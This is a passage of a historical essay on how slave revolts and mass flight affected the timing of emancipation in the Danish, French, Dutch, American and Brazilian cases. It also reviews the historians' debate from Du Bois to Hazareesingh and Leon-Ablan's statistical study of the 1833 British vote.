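Lectio also reprints an account by Frederik von Scholten, the customs officer there. The crowd wrecked the police office and plundered three houses, and most of the white residents hid or fled to ships in the harbor. Frederik wrote to his brother Peter, the governor-general, begging him to come at once. Peter arrived at about three in the afternoon, walked into the crowd and declared them free.

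Hüsgen disputes the common Danish memory of von Scholten as the man who freed the slaves, pointing out that the governor had earlier proposed a sixteen-year transition with compensation for owners. Hüsgen also finds no support in the records for some writers' suspicion that von Scholten had a secret agreement with John Gottlieb, known as General Buddhoe, one of the leaders of the revolt. A hostile correspondent of the Danish newspaper *Fædrelandet* is a good witness because he had no wish to flatter the slaves. He complained that August that they had seized their freedom instead of receiving it as a gift.

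The king confirmed Governor von Scholten's decree, according to the National Park Service, but von Scholten lost his post. Prosecutors charged him with high treason and neglect of duty, and he won an acquittal only on appeal in 1852.

The revolt brought freedom forward by eleven years. For 22,000 people, that meant about 240,000 fewer person-years of slavery, or a little over 200,000 after allowing for deaths at the rate above. These figures may be too high, because Denmark might have shortened the twelve years anyway. The French islands were now free, and people on St John could already escape by boat to Tortola, a British island a few miles away. But even if Denmark had cut the period in half, the revolt would have brought freedom forward by five years, about as much as the highest plausible estimate for Jamaica.

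The freed islanders gained little besides their freedom. Soldiers brutally put down further unrest on the plantations, and courts-martial sentenced some of the alleged leaders to death. The state later compensated the owners but gave the freed people nothing. Theodoridis, Rönnbäck and Galli (2024), in *The failed promise of freedom*, describe how a Labor Act of 1849 bound field workers to yearly contracts at fixed, very low wages. Using tax registers from 1830 to 1870, they find that wealth inequality on St Croix did not fall after emancipation. Planters held nearly all the farmland and sold very little of it.

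### Martinique, May 1848

Revolutionaries in Paris overthrew King Louis-Philippe in February 1848 and set up a provisional republican government. Reform of slavery had been slow under the king. A parliamentary commission had recommended gradual emancipation in 1843, and a law of 1845 gave enslaved people the right to buy their freedom.

François Arago, the minister for the colonies, at first planned to leave the question of slavery to the assembly that voters would soon elect. Sainton (2003), in *De l’état d’esclave à ” l’état de citoyen*, recounts that the abolitionist Victor Schoelcher, just back from Senegal, persuaded him on 3 March to act sooner. Schoelcher then led a commission that did most of its work in little more than a month. The government signed the abolition decree on 27 April.

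Schoelcher's haste may have mattered a great deal. French voters had elected the new assembly on 23 April, and most of its 851 members were moderates who might well have preferred a slower scheme. Only about sixty belonged to the socialist-leaning left.

News of the revolution reached the French Caribbean on 26 March, and enslaved people soon learned that the new government intended to free them. Many refused to work. PNR Martinique's *22 mai 1848 quand les esclaves arrachent leur liberte eux memes* (2021) explains that people on Martinique remembered that France had reversed its first abolition, and feared that it would not keep this promise either.

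On 21 May the authorities arrested Romain, a man enslaved on the Duchamp estate, for playing a drum. His fellow workers protested. The deputy mayor of the port of Saint-Pierre, Pierre-Marie Pory-Papy, overrode the mayor and released Romain the next morning, but people stayed in the streets and clashed with soldiers and slaveholders. Rioters burned down a house where several planter families had taken refuge, and people died on both sides. On 23 May the town council called for immediate abolition. The same day, the governor, Claude Rostoland, declared slavery over, although he had no authority to do so.

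Without the revolt, enslaved people on Martinique would have been freed in early August. The decree abolished slavery in each colony two months after its promulgation there, according to the translation in The Liberator's *Abolition in French Colonies*. François-Auguste Perrinon, who had served on Schoelcher's commission, promulgated it on Martinique on 4 June. His official version, Gouvernement de la Martinique's *Arrêté portant promulgation à la Martinique, des divers décrets relatifs à l'abolition*, omits the delay because slavery on the island had already ended. Two months from 4 June is 4 August, so the revolt freed about 75,000 people 73 days earlier, a gain of some 15,000 person-years of freedom.

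Events in the other French colonies support this estimate. The governor of Guadeloupe declared freedom on 27 May because he feared that the revolt would spread there. In French Guiana, where there was no revolt, slavery ended on schedule in August. According to Dorigny's *20th December 1848*, the government's commissioner arrived on Réunion, in the Indian Ocean, in October, refused the planters' request for a few months' delay, and freed everyone two months after promulgating the decree.

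| Place | People enslaved | When freedom was due | When freedom came | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish islands | about 22,000 | July 1859 | 3 July 1848 | 11 years |
| Martinique | about 75,000 | 4 August 1848 | 23 May 1848 | 10 weeks |
| Guadeloupe | about 87,000 | early August 1848 | 27 May 1848 | 10 weeks |
| French Guiana | about 12,500 | 10 August 1848 | 10 August 1848 | none |
| Réunion | about 65,000 | 20 December 1848 | 20 December 1848 | none |

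Dorigny claims that enslaved people on Réunion had no desire to revolt. Nobody can really know that, and people who expect to be free by the end of the year have a good reason to wait even if they want to revolt. The planters had little hope of keeping slavery, because Britain had abolished it in its neighboring colonies.

These figures include only each revolt's effect where it happened. News of the unrest on Martinique had reached St Croix before July, along with news of French abolition. If news of the unrest encouraged people there to march on Frederiksted, the Martinique revolt may have shortened slavery more on the Danish islands than on Martinique itself.

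### The Dutch colonies, 1863

The Netherlands kept slavery for another fifteen years. Its parliament passed an emancipation law in 1862, and on 1 July 1863 about 45,000 people became free, most of them in Suriname, on the South American mainland. The government paid owners 300 guilders for each person in Suriname. It also required most of the adults freed there to work under contract for ten more years.

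No large revolt came shortly before the Dutch emancipation law. Curaçao had a major one in 1795, and the last great war between Suriname's maroons and the colony ended in the 1790s. Marques is therefore right to reject Nelly Schmidt's claim that a revolt precipitated every emancipation, including the Dutch one. Her claim does fit the Danish case very well.

France and the Netherlands shared the small island of St Martin, and after France abolished slavery in 1848, anyone enslaved on the Dutch side could walk across the border to freedom. The Dutch owners realized that they could not keep their workers by force and began treating them as free. Legally these people remained slaves until 1863, when the Dutch government paid their owners 100 guilders for each person, half the rate on the other Dutch islands.

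### Nat Turner and the Virginia vote

In August 1831, four months before the Jamaican revolt, the enslaved preacher Nat Turner led a revolt in Southampton County, Virginia. His followers killed about fifty-five white people in two days, including many children. In return, militiamen and mobs killed dozens of black people, most of whom had taken no part. The state hanged Turner and about twenty others.

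At first the revolt seemed to help the cause of emancipation. That November, Virginia's governor, John Floyd, wrote in his diary that he meant to get a gradual abolition law passed before he left office. But in public he blamed northern agitators and black preachers, and asked the legislature for tighter controls.

In January 1832 the Virginia House of Delegates openly debated whether to end slavery. Thomas Jefferson Randolph, a grandson of the former president, proposed that children born to enslaved mothers on or after 4 July 1840 become state property, the women at eighteen and the men at twenty-one. The state would hire them out until they had earned the cost of sending them out of the country. Nobody would have left slavery under this plan before 1858, and owners could have sold the children to other states before they reached those ages.

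The House voted 73 to 58 against a motion declaring it expedient to legislate for abolition. The motion would have passed if eight members had changed sides. Most of its support came from the western counties, where few people owned slaves. Eastern planters had far more to lose, and their counties had more seats than their white population justified.

The legislature then tightened its control over black people. It banned them from preaching and from holding religious meetings without white supervision, and took away free black people's right to a jury in most criminal trials. Alabama made it a crime to teach black people to read, and North Carolina took the vote from free black men in 1835. Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, published a review of the Virginia debate in which he argued that emancipation was impractical and that slavery was not wrong. Southern politicians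 later took up his arguments.

Some of these measures might have come without Turner's revolt. Virginia and North Carolina had already restricted the teaching of black people, and William Lloyd Garrison had alarmed slaveholders by founding *The Liberator* in Boston that January. Even so, the revolt probably did more to strengthen slavery in the South than to weaken it. The Jamaican revolt had a different effect because the British voters it horrified lived thousands of miles away and mostly owned no slaves, while Virginia's legislators lived among the people they feared and many owned slaves.

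### Fugitives and the conflict of the 1850s

Relatively few enslaved people escaped from the American South before the Civil War. Census takers recorded 1,011 fugitives for 1850 and 803 for 1860, when nearly four million people were enslaved. Owners probably failed to report some escapes, but even five times the 1860 count would have been only one enslaved person in a thousand.

Fugitives caused more political conflict than their numbers would suggest because the Constitution required free states to give them up. Many northerners who were content to leave southern slavery alone did not want to take part in it. A new Fugitive Slave Act, passed in 1850, allowed federal marshals to order bystanders to help catch a runaway, and anyone who hid one risked a fine and prison. The accused had no jury and could not testify. The commissioner who decided the case received ten dollars for sending the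 accused into slavery and five for letting them go.

At Christiana, Pennsylvania, in 1851, black residents fought a party that had come to seize four fugitives, and the slaveholder leading it was killed. Federal prosecutors charged dozens of people with treason but convicted none. In 1854 the government filled Boston with troops to return one fugitive, Anthony Burns, to Virginia, spending many times his market price. Massachusetts responded by passing a law that made such seizures much harder.

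When South Carolina announced its reasons for leaving the Union in December 1860, it complained at length that northern states had stopped returning fugitives. But the states that lost the most people to flight, including Maryland, Kentucky and Missouri, never left the Union, while the states of the Deep South, which lost very few, left first. The main political fight was over whether slavery could spread to the western territories. Fugitives intensified that fight by making slavery visible in the North and by persuading southern politicians that northern promises were worthless.

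### Flight to Union lines

The American Civil War turned flight into a mass movement. On the night of 23 May 1861, three enslaved men named Frank Baker, Shepard Mallory and James Townsend rowed to Fort Monroe, a Union post on the Virginia coast. The Confederates had been using them to build a gun battery nearby. The next day a Confederate officer came under a flag of truce to ask for them back, citing the Fugitive Slave Act.

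The Union commander, Benjamin Butler, a lawyer, replied that Virginia could hardly claim to be a foreign country and also demand its rights under American law. He said he would keep the men as "contraband of war", a term for enemy goods that an army may seize, because they had been working for the enemy's army. Washington let his decision stand, and by the end of July about 900 people had reached the fort.

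Other generals had to decide the same question. Henry Halleck, who commanded in Missouri, ordered his troops in November to keep fugitives out of their camps, while some soldiers elsewhere hid them from their owners. Congress gradually made the policy uniform:

- In August 1861 it ended owners' claims to people they had put to work for the Confederate forces.
- In March 1862 it forbade army and navy officers to return any fugitive.
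- In July 1862 it declared free anyone who escaped from a disloyal owner and reached Union lines.

President Abraham Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation of 1 January 1863 declared that all enslaved people in areas still in rebellion were free. It also opened the army to black men, and about 180,000 served.

Roughly half a million people, about one in eight of those enslaved in 1860, had come under Union control by the end of the war. Not all of them had run away. When the navy captured the Sea Islands of South Carolina in November 1861, the planters fled and about 10,000 enslaved people stayed where they were. Nobody counted how many others walked to the army and how many waited for it to reach them. Many of those who escaped died of disease in crowded camps.

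W. E. B. Du Bois called this movement a general strike in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935). He argued that enslaved workers waited until they could see which way the war was going, then took their labor from the Confederacy, which needed it to grow food and dig fortifications, and gave it to the Union. Critics have objected that a strike needs an organization and a demand, and that seven in eight enslaved people never reached Union lines before the war ended. Du Bois used the word loosely, but he was right about the effect on labor. Planters' families complained throughout the war that the people who had stayed were working less. In October 1862 the Confederacy exempted from military service one white man on each plantation with at least twenty enslaved people. It badly needed those men at the front, so the exemption is good evidence of how much it had to give up to keep the plantations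 under control.

### Who freed the slaves?

Ira Berlin and James McPherson disagreed in the 1990s over how much the fugitives had achieved, and each wrote an essay titled "Who Freed the Slaves?". Berlin had directed a project to publish the emancipation records in the National Archives, and McPherson was a leading historian of the Civil War.

Berlin argued that enslaved people were the first to treat the Civil War as a war over slavery. Lincoln had promised to leave slavery alone where it existed, and in 1861 he revoked a general's order freeing enslaved people in Missouri. Fugitives arrived at army camps with information and a willingness to work, which forced soldiers to choose between helping them and helping their owners. The soldiers' decisions went up to their generals, and then to Congress and the president. Berlin did not claim that the fugitives could have ended slavery without the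 army, or that Lincoln's proclamation made no difference.

McPherson replied that enslaved people had been running away for generations without ending slavery. He argued that the war made the difference, and that there would have been no war if Lincoln had lost the election of 1860 or had compromised with the South afterward. In his view, most enslaved people became free because Union armies came to them, and they could lose their freedom again if the armies retreated. Confederate troops who invaded Pennsylvania in 1863 seized black residents and sent them south.

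McPherson seems right that Union armies were necessary, but his argument doesn't show that the fugitives were unimportant, because a war for the Union did not have to become a war against slavery. If the Union had taken Richmond, the Confederate capital, in the spring of 1862, the southern states might have returned with slavery largely intact. By then, flight had led Congress to forbid officers to return fugitives. If no one had fled, radical members of Congress would still have attacked slavery, but an army that had never dealt with fugitives would have given them much less support.

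The war and the fugitives together hastened abolition, but by how much is very uncertain. In December 1862 Lincoln proposed compensating any state that abolished slavery before 1900. If that was roughly what a cautious opponent of slavery thought he could get by consent, the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery up to thirty-five years early. The war accounts for most of that gain. The fugitives may have brought Union policy forward by only a year or two, but its timing mattered most in those years.

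### São Paulo, 1887 to 1888

Brazil had already committed to ending slavery gradually. A law of 1871 freed children born to enslaved mothers, though owners could make them work until they were twenty-one. Another law, in 1885, freed people over sixty after a further period of service. It also lowered the official price of everyone else each year, so that it would reach zero after thirteen years, around 1900. Owners registered about 723,000 enslaved people in 1887.

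The coffee province of São Paulo had about 107,000 enslaved people. In October 1886 parliament abolished whipping as a criminal punishment, so owners could no longer have the authorities flog a captured runaway. People began to leave the plantations, at first in small groups and then, during 1887, by the hundreds. Antônio Bento, a lawyer in São Paulo city, led a network called the *caifazes*, whose members visited plantations in disguise to urge people to leave. Railway workers hid fugitives on trains. Many headed for Santos, the province's port, where residents had largely stopped tolerating slavery and fugitives lived in a settlement called Jabaquara.

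Historians disagree about who organized these departures. Older accounts stress Bento and his friends, while the historian Maria Helena Machado gives more weight to enslaved people's own plans. The records probably exaggerate the abolitionists' part, because the *caifazes* left memoirs and few of the people who walked off the plantations did.

The police could not stop people leaving in such numbers, and planters asked for the army. In October 1887 soldiers went after a large armed group that had marched from Capivari toward Santos. The soldiers killed some and caught others, but many got away. That month the officers of the Military Club, led by Marshal Deodoro da Fonseca, petitioned Princess Isabel, the regent, not to make soldiers hunt fugitives. The government rejected the petition, but it could no longer count on the army for this work.

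São Paulo's planters went from opposing abolition to supporting it within months. The next coffee harvest would begin in about May, and a planter with no pickers would lose it. Many freed their workers on condition that they stay for the harvest, or offered wages to people who had fled other slaveholders. By the end of 1887, Antônio Prado, a planter and senator who had helped pass the cautious law of 1885, was calling for rapid abolition.

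Immigrants gave the planters another source of labor. About 32,000, mostly Italians, reached the province in 1887 and some 90,000 in 1888, many with passages the province had paid for. This made it easier to give up slavery, and the planters had begun arranging immigration before the mass departures. But with immigration alone, they could have replaced enslaved workers over several years instead of hurriedly freeing people they still needed.

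By 1888 the provinces had very different amounts to lose from abolition. Planters in the older coffee lands of Rio de Janeiro province held out longer because their soil was worn out, few immigrants wanted to work there, and they had borrowed heavily with enslaved people as security. Ceará, in the far north, had declared slavery over in 1884. A severe drought had led owners there to sell many enslaved people to the south, and boatmen in its main port had refused to carry any more to the ships.

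A new cabinet introduced a bill in May 1888 to end slavery immediately, without compensating the owners. The Chamber of Deputies passed it by 83 votes to 9, and eight of the nine came from Rio de Janeiro province. Princess Isabel signed it on 13 May. The law came about twelve years ahead of the 1885 schedule. Public campaigns in the cities and the example of other countries contributed, but both had been present for years before São Paulo's planters suddenly gave way. The mass departures best explain why abolition came in 1888.

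### What successful flight needed

People who fled needed a place where they could make a living. Union camps offered work and rations, though these were often miserable. Fugitives in Santos could load coffee on the docks. On St Croix, planters held nearly all the land, so people could not move to unoccupied land, which may be why they marched on a town and demanded a change in the law.

A refuge was of little use if the people there would send fugitives back. Jamaica's mountains became much less useful once the maroons had signed treaties agreeing to return runaways. Fort Monroe had been inside a slave state all along, but it became a refuge only when Butler decided not to send fugitives back. People in the surrounding counties heard of his decision within days.

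Mass flight also required owners to lose the use of force on their own side of the border. In the 1850s, fugitives who reached Canada were safe, and many northerners would help them get there. But hardly anyone from the cotton states got that far, because patrols and neighbors caught most fugitives within a few miles of home. During the Civil War, many patrollers were away in the army, and in São Paulo, soldiers did not want to catch fugitives.

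Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula for the value of running away shows why flight could grow so suddenly. The value depends on γ, the chance that a runaway ends up with another owner who uses force. Suppose a district's patrols can catch nine runaways a month. If ten people leave in a month, γ is 0.9, and the value of running away falls short of the value of freedom by nine times the average coercion. If a hundred leave, γ is 0.09, and the shortfall is only about a tenth of the average coercion. Each person who leaves makes flight safer for the others, so a district that has had few runaways for decades can empty within weeks.

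For the same reason, leaving early was dangerous. The first ten people to leave would nearly all be caught, and they could not know whether another ninety would follow. News that a general refused to return fugitives, or that soldiers would not chase them, gave many people a reason to leave at the same time. Organizers such as the *caifazes* could also get everyone on a plantation to leave together.

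Owners who could no longer bring back runaways had to persuade people to stay. On St Martin and in São Paulo, many did this by treating them as free before the law required it. Planters in the Confederacy had less to offer, since their money was losing value and the Union army was often only a few days' walk away.

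## How historians have judged the role of resistance, 1935 to 2026

Thomas Clarkson's 1808 history of the British campaign against the slave trade included a map on which streams named after the trade's opponents join into widening rivers. For over a century, British historians likewise credited abolition largely to such campaigners, as Reginald Coupland, a professor at Oxford, still did in 1933. In these accounts, enslaved people appeared mostly as victims whose suffering moved others to act.

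France credited Victor Schoelcher with abolition, and the United States credited Abraham Lincoln. Hazareesingh (2025), in *Daring to be Free*, describes the Emancipation Memorial put up in Washington in 1876, in which Lincoln stretches his hand over a crouching black man with broken shackles. Some American historians, including Ulrich Phillips, the leading authority on the plantation South in the early twentieth century, even portrayed enslaved people as mostly contented.

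### Four books, 1935 to 1944

In 1935 W. E. B. Du Bois answered Phillips's generation of historians by writing that the slaves who fled during the Civil War had carried out a general strike. Three years later C. L. R. James gave ordinary field workers much of the credit for winning the war in Haiti.

Herbert Aptheker's *American Negro Slave Revolts* (1943) attacked the idea that enslaved people were content by counting about 250 revolts and conspiracies in American history. Aptheker included an event only if it involved at least ten enslaved people, they apparently wanted freedom, and people at the time described it as a revolt or plot. Many of the 250 were plots known mainly from confessions. Even if every plot was real, the count shows how often people wanted to rebel but is little evidence of how their rebellions affected slavery.

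Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished slavery because its sugar colonies were in decline and no longer served its industrial economy. He called the abolitionists' campaign "one of the greatest propaganda movements of all time". In a late chapter he complained that most writers had ignored the slaves, and argued that by 1833 Britain could choose only between emancipation from above and from below. He never worked out how much the revolts contributed to the economic decline. Drescher's *Econocide* later seriously weakened the book's economic argument, at least for the abolition of the slave trade in 1807, but the chapter on the slaves doesn't depend on that argument.

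### Enslaved people as the main actors

After 1945 the history of resistance had political uses. James campaigned against colonial rule and Aptheker for civil rights in the United States. Jamaica made Samuel Sharpe a national hero. Not all professional historians took up the subject. Gabriel Debien left it out of his major study of slavery in the French Caribbean because, he said, nobody had yet gathered the documents.

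Eugene Genovese tried to identify when resistance became a threat to slavery itself. He argued in *From Rebellion to Revolution* that before the late eighteenth century, rebels wanted to escape and rebuild an older way of life. In his view, they turned against slavery as an institution only as part of the democratic revolutions, whose slogans they adopted. Hazareesingh finds this division too strict, because he thinks some early rebels already had universal aims and nineteenth-century rebels in Cuba and Brazil still drew on African traditions.

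Other historians gave enslaved people a larger part in abolition than Genovese had. Hilary Beckles, a historian from Barbados, described an "ethos of self-emancipation" among enslaved people in the Caribbean. Nelly Schmidt's 2005 French history of abolition treated everything from poisonings to daily survival as part of one struggle that eventually ended slavery.

By then many specialists were moving away from stories of heroes. Carolyn Fick's work on Haiti and Vincent Brown's on Jamaica concentrated on the rank and file, who often disagreed with their leaders about what freedom should mean. The French historian Frédéric Régent thinks "resistance" now covers so much that it has lost its meaning, and would limit it to acts that materially damaged production, such as strikes, sabotage and flight. Saidiya Hartman, an American scholar, questioned how much emancipation had changed, describing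 it as a passage from one kind of servitude to another. The labor laws on St Croix after 1848 give her view some support, although planters there could no longer sell people's children.

### Marques's case against the rebels as abolitionists

João Pedro Marques calls research on resistance a major gain for scholarship, but he objects that some historians replaced the old stereotype of the docile slave with an equally false one of the slave who was always in revolt, and then made the rebels the main agents of abolition. Besides Schmidt, he names Aptheker, Beckles, Richard Hart and Elikia M'Bokolo.

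Marques first argues that slaves revolted for centuries without ending slavery anywhere. The followers of Spartacus fought Roman armies for two years, and in the ninth century the Zanj rebels of southern Iraq held out for fourteen years. Marques uses such cases to pose a dilemma for Schmidt. If revolt is by nature opposition to slavery as an institution, she must explain why so much of it in the ancient world never led to abolition. If the ancient rebels only wanted to escape, she must explain why people who did the same things in the Caribbean had a different purpose.

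The dilemma is a problem for the view that resistance alone wore slavery down, but less of one for the view that revolts began to matter when circumstances changed. A revolt in Rome could not alarm legislators who owned no slaves and answered to antislavery voters, because Rome had none.

Marques also argues that many rebels wanted freedom for themselves and were content to leave others enslaved. The Jamaican maroons agreed to return runaways, and the first leaders in Saint-Domingue offered to send most of their followers back to work. The three men who rowed to Fort Monroe in 1861 were probably thinking of their own safety too, but the army's response to them began to change federal policy.

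The evidence about rebels' aims is also lopsided. Hazareesingh notes that more than 6,000 slave narratives survive in the United States, but most contain little about violent resistance because their authors did not want to upset white readers. Revolt leaders rarely lived to write anything. Nat Turner's *Confessions*, which a white lawyer took down in jail, is the only account by a leader that Hazareesingh knows of. Historians therefore know what a few leaders offered in negotiations, but very little about what most rebels hoped for.

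Marques's third argument is that most countries abolished slavery without a recent revolt. He is right about the number of countries. Chile in 1823 and Mexico in 1829 are typical of the Spanish American republics, where slavery was already small. But most enslaved people lived in places that had a large revolt or mass flight shortly before emancipation. Saint-Domingue, the British colonies, the Danish islands, Martinique, Guadeloupe, the United States and Brazil all did, and together they held about 6.2 million enslaved people. French Guiana, Réunion and the Dutch colonies, which had no such revolt or flight, held a little over 120,000. Adding the smaller republics would not change this comparison much.

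That comparison can't show that the revolts caused emancipation. Nearly two-thirds of the 6.2 million people were in the United States, where fugitives could flee in such numbers only because of the war, and most of the British colonies had no revolt of their own in the years before 1833. But it does mean that most governments ended slavery without a recent revolt, even though most of the people freed lived under governments that had faced one.

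Besides complaining about reversed cause and effect, Marques devotes a chapter, "History or Ideology?", to looking for the opposing theory's origins in politics. Its political origins are easy to find, but they don't show that the theory is wrong. Clarkson also had a cause when he wrote the history of his own campaign.

### The commentaries and Marques's reply

Ten commentaries follow Marques's essay in Drescher and Emmer's volume. Beckles rejects the essay completely. Marques subtitled it "An Overinterpretation", and Beckles gave his reply the same title but changed the subtitle to "A Misinterpretation".

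Robin Blackburn and David Geggus argue that revolt played a more limited role. Blackburn has long held that slavery fell when resistance coincided with a political crisis and an antislavery movement. Geggus considers the revolt in Saint-Domingue indispensable to emancipation there. Marques can accept much of this because he treats Saint-Domingue, Barbados, Demerara and Jamaica as exceptions to what he calls "the general rule", though how much these exceptions matter depends on whether one counts countries or people.

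Seymour Drescher agrees with Marques that revolts went on for centuries before anyone organized against slavery, and that rebel generals rarely led the way to emancipation. But he thinks revolts in the British colonies changed in character. The rebels in Demerara and Jamaica mostly spared white lives and made demands about work, so their risings came to look like popular protest in Britain. Abolitionists could defend such rebels. David Brion Davis, who also contributed a commentary, had drawn attention to the same restraint in *Inhuman Bondage* (2006). If they are right, both the revolts themselves and the rebels' conduct affected British politics.

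Peter Blanchard and John Thornton discuss subjects that don't fit easily into a debate over whether rebels or reformers ended slavery. Blanchard writes about enslaved soldiers in the Spanish American wars of independence, who weakened slavery by joining armies, often on a promise of freedom, rather than through revolt or abolitionism. Thornton writes about Africa, where many captives had lived in states that practised slavery. His earlier research traced some of the Haitian rebels' ideas about kings and war to the kingdom of Kongo. Both subjects lend some support to Marques's view that people could fight for freedom without a general theory against slavery.

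Pieter Emmer writes about the Dutch Caribbean, which probably supports Marques best, because the Dutch parliament abolished slavery without a recent revolt to frighten it. David Eltis and Stanley Engerman discuss revolts on slave ships. These revolts reduced the trade, as Eltis had found with other colleagues, but governments went on protecting it for more than a century afterwards. Olivier Pétré-Grenouilleau calls the relation between resistance and abolitionism "a multifaceted issue", a description both sides would probably accept.

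Marques answers his commentators in a closing chapter, "Afterthoughts". According to a review quoted on the publisher's page for Drescher and Emmer, the debate is lively but remains open to further development.

### Whether revolt needs an abolition movement

A view between those of Marques and Beckles is that revolts hastened emancipation mainly where an abolition movement already existed to use them. Michael Craton came close to this view when he called resistance and emancipation intertwined by the 1830s. The emancipations from Saint-Domingue to Brazil provide a rough test of it. The last column of the table below gives the part of the change in date that revolt or flight may explain.

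| Emancipation | Revolt or mass flight shortly before | Organized abolition movement | Who decided | Estimated change in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue, 1793 | Revolt since 1791 | Small, in Paris only | French commissioners in the colony | About 55 years earlier |
| Gran Colombia, 1821 (newborns only) | Enslaved men serving in the wars of independence | None of any size | Congress | Unknown |
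| British colonies, 1833 | Jamaica, 1831 to 1832 | Very large | Parliament | 1 to 5 years earlier |
| Danish islands, 1848 | St Croix, the same day | Small | Governor, then king | 5 to 11 years earlier |
| Martinique and Guadeloupe, 1848 | Martinique, the same month | Small, with Schoelcher in office | Governors, after a decree in Paris | 10 weeks earlier |
| French Guiana and Réunion, 1848 | None | The same | Government in Paris | None |
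| Dutch colonies, 1863 | None | Small | Parliament | None apparent |
| United States, 1865 | Mass flight from 1861 | Large, in the North | Congress, president and states | Perhaps 1 to 2 years earlier |
| Brazil, 1888 | Mass flight from 1886 | Large, in the cities | Parliament | Up to 12 years earlier |

Britain, the United States and Brazil all fit the middle position. So do several revolts that are missing from the table because no emancipation followed. Enslaved people in Bahia revolted repeatedly between 1806 and 1835, but Brazil kept slavery until 1888. Cuba had large revolts in 1843 and 1844 but kept slavery until 1886. In Virginia, Nat Turner's revolt led to harsher laws. None of these three places had a strong abolition movement at the time.

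Saint-Domingue and St Croix do not fit, because they saw two of the largest changes in the table without a powerful movement pressing for abolition in either colony or in the capital that ruled it. Demerara does not fit either. It had a great revolt in 1823, when Britain had a newly organized campaign, but Parliament waited another ten years to abolish slavery.

A better fit for these cases is that the government facing the revolt either lacked the force to restore slavery or had nearly given up defending it. The commissioners in Saint-Domingue had too few soldiers. Denmark, France and Brazil had already committed to ending slavery, and Brazilian officers no longer wanted to chase fugitives. The Union was at war with the owners. A strong abolition movement can bring a government to this point, as Britain's nearly had by 1832, but so can defeat or a change of regime. These cases can't confirm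 the condition, though, because it was derived from them.

The nine emancipations are a poor basis for any firm rule because they are few and were not independent. The French colonies shared one decree, the crowd on St Croix had heard about Martinique, and owners on the Dutch side of St Martin lost control of their workers because France had freed the other side. If the nine are counted separately and there are three explanations (revolt, movement and decision-maker), the formula Fearon uses gives 9 − 3 − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom. If the four rows from 1848 to 1863 count as one case, six cases remain. Adding war and foreign example as explanations then leaves 6 − 5 − 1 = 0, so a historian could fit almost any story to the table.

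The British and American figures in the last column are also much closer to guesses than those for Denmark, France and Brazil, because those three countries had written timetables to measure from.

### A statistical study of the British vote

Comparing members of one parliament is one way around the shortage of countries. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, an unfinished draft by Leon-Ablan (2024), compares the members for 192 borough constituencies in England and Wales. It uses records of the compensation Britain paid to slave owners to find out where the owners lived and in which colonies they held people. A borough counts as more exposed to revolt if more of its residents owned people in colonies that had a revolt with at least 1,000 participants between 1823 and 1832.

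More exposed boroughs were more likely to have a member who voted with the abolitionists in 1833. In his main estimate, doubling the number of affected owners raises that probability by about nine percentage points. Across the boroughs, the revolts account for between 37 and 43 votes. This is a large effect, since only 89 of the 192 boroughs had a member who voted with the abolitionists.

Leon-Ablan explains the link between revolt and abolition through the owners' financial interests. A revolt destroyed buildings, raised the cost of security and made enslaved people in that colony a riskier investment. Owners in Britain then preferred to give them up in return for compensation, and pressed their members of Parliament for this. He points to the Marquis of Chandos, chairman of the West India lobby, who declared himself an abolitionist early in 1833 and claimed compensation for 379 enslaved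 people in Jamaica.

He also checks whether exposed boroughs were already more hostile to slavery. They were no more likely than other boroughs to have a candidate who had pledged to support abolition, or to elect one. The result also holds within Jamaica, when he compares owners in the four western parishes, where the Baptist War took place, with owners elsewhere on the island. This comparison is clever because the same laws and much the same sugar market applied in both areas.

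The main difficulty with this explanation is the voting evidence. The decisive reading of the bill passed unopposed, so there is no list of who supported it. Leon-Ablan instead uses seven votes on compensation and apprenticeship, all of which the abolitionists lost, so whatever influenced those 37 to 43 votes did not pass the Act. The explanation also does not fit these votes well. An owner who wanted good terms had little reason to want his MP to side with Thomas Fowell Buxton on apprenticeship, because every extra year of unpaid work was worth money to him.

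His comparison between colonies is also weaker than it looks. Ownership in Jamaica and Guyana, which had revolts, has a statistically significant effect on votes, while ownership in Barbados, Antigua and St Vincent, which had no large revolt in the period, does not. But the estimated effect for St Vincent (0.17) is larger than the one for Jamaica (0.15), and falls short of significance only because it is less precise. The comparison therefore can't rule out that owners in St Vincent voted the same way as owners in Jamaica.

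The evidence on prices is suggestive at best. Jamaican slave prices fell after a revolt there in the winter of 1823–24, but Parliament had adopted amelioration a few months earlier, which gave buyers another reason for caution. The price series ends before the Baptist War, and Ward's infant survival figures suggest more confidence among Jamaican owners than the falling prices do.

Even without flaws, this study could not explain the date of emancipation. It compares boroughs with one another, so it does not measure the effect of anything that influenced all of them equally, such as national anger over the missionaries. The total effect of the revolts could therefore be larger than the study finds. Other statistical work on abolition mostly deals with different causes. Leon-Ablan cites a 2022 study of Brazil by Seyler and Silve, who found that districts with more slavery opposed abolition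 and those with more immigrants tended to support it.

### The books of 2025 and 2026

Sudhir Hazareesingh, a political historian at Oxford, published the most discussed recent book on the subject in 2025. It covers four centuries of resistance, including flight, poisoning, religion, self-harm and storytelling as well as war. In the preface he writes that "the true abolitionists were the enslaved men and women", which sounds like Schmidt's position.

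Hazareesingh says that he is not writing a history of emancipation or of the abolition movements, and that the overthrow of slavery should not be the only measure of resistance. He compares the rebels to the French Resistance of the 1940s, which did not defeat Germany but kept a sense of national dignity alive. He adds a much fuller account of what enslaved people thought and how they organized, especially women and people still in Africa. He says less about why Parliament voted when it did, because he brings in the abolitionists mainly to contrast them with the enslaved. In an interview, Prospect's *Sudhir Hazareesingh* (2025), he calls the abolitionists "ambivalent about black power".

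Reviewers in *The Times*, the *Irish Times* and the *Financial Times* praised the book. Thomson (2025) also admired it in *The liberating power of vodou*, but objected that it barely mentions that maroons fought only for their own liberty. He pointed out that Jamaica's maroons helped crush a rising of poor black Jamaicans at Morant Bay in 1865. He is right about Jamaica, but other maroons behaved differently. Palmares, a seventeenth-century maroon settlement in Brazil with about 20,000 people at its height, took in new fugitives, Indigenous people and poor whites.

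The military historian Jeremy Black was much harsher. In StrategyPage's *Book Review*, reprinted from *The New Criterion*, he called the book simplistic and partisan and said it ignored the other causes of slavery's decline, above all in Brazil, where slavery was shrinking before abolition. The number of enslaved people in Brazil did fall by half, from about 1.5 million in 1872, by 1887. But some of that decline came from enslaved people running away or saving to buy their freedom, and a slow decline doesn't explain why parliament acted in May 1888.

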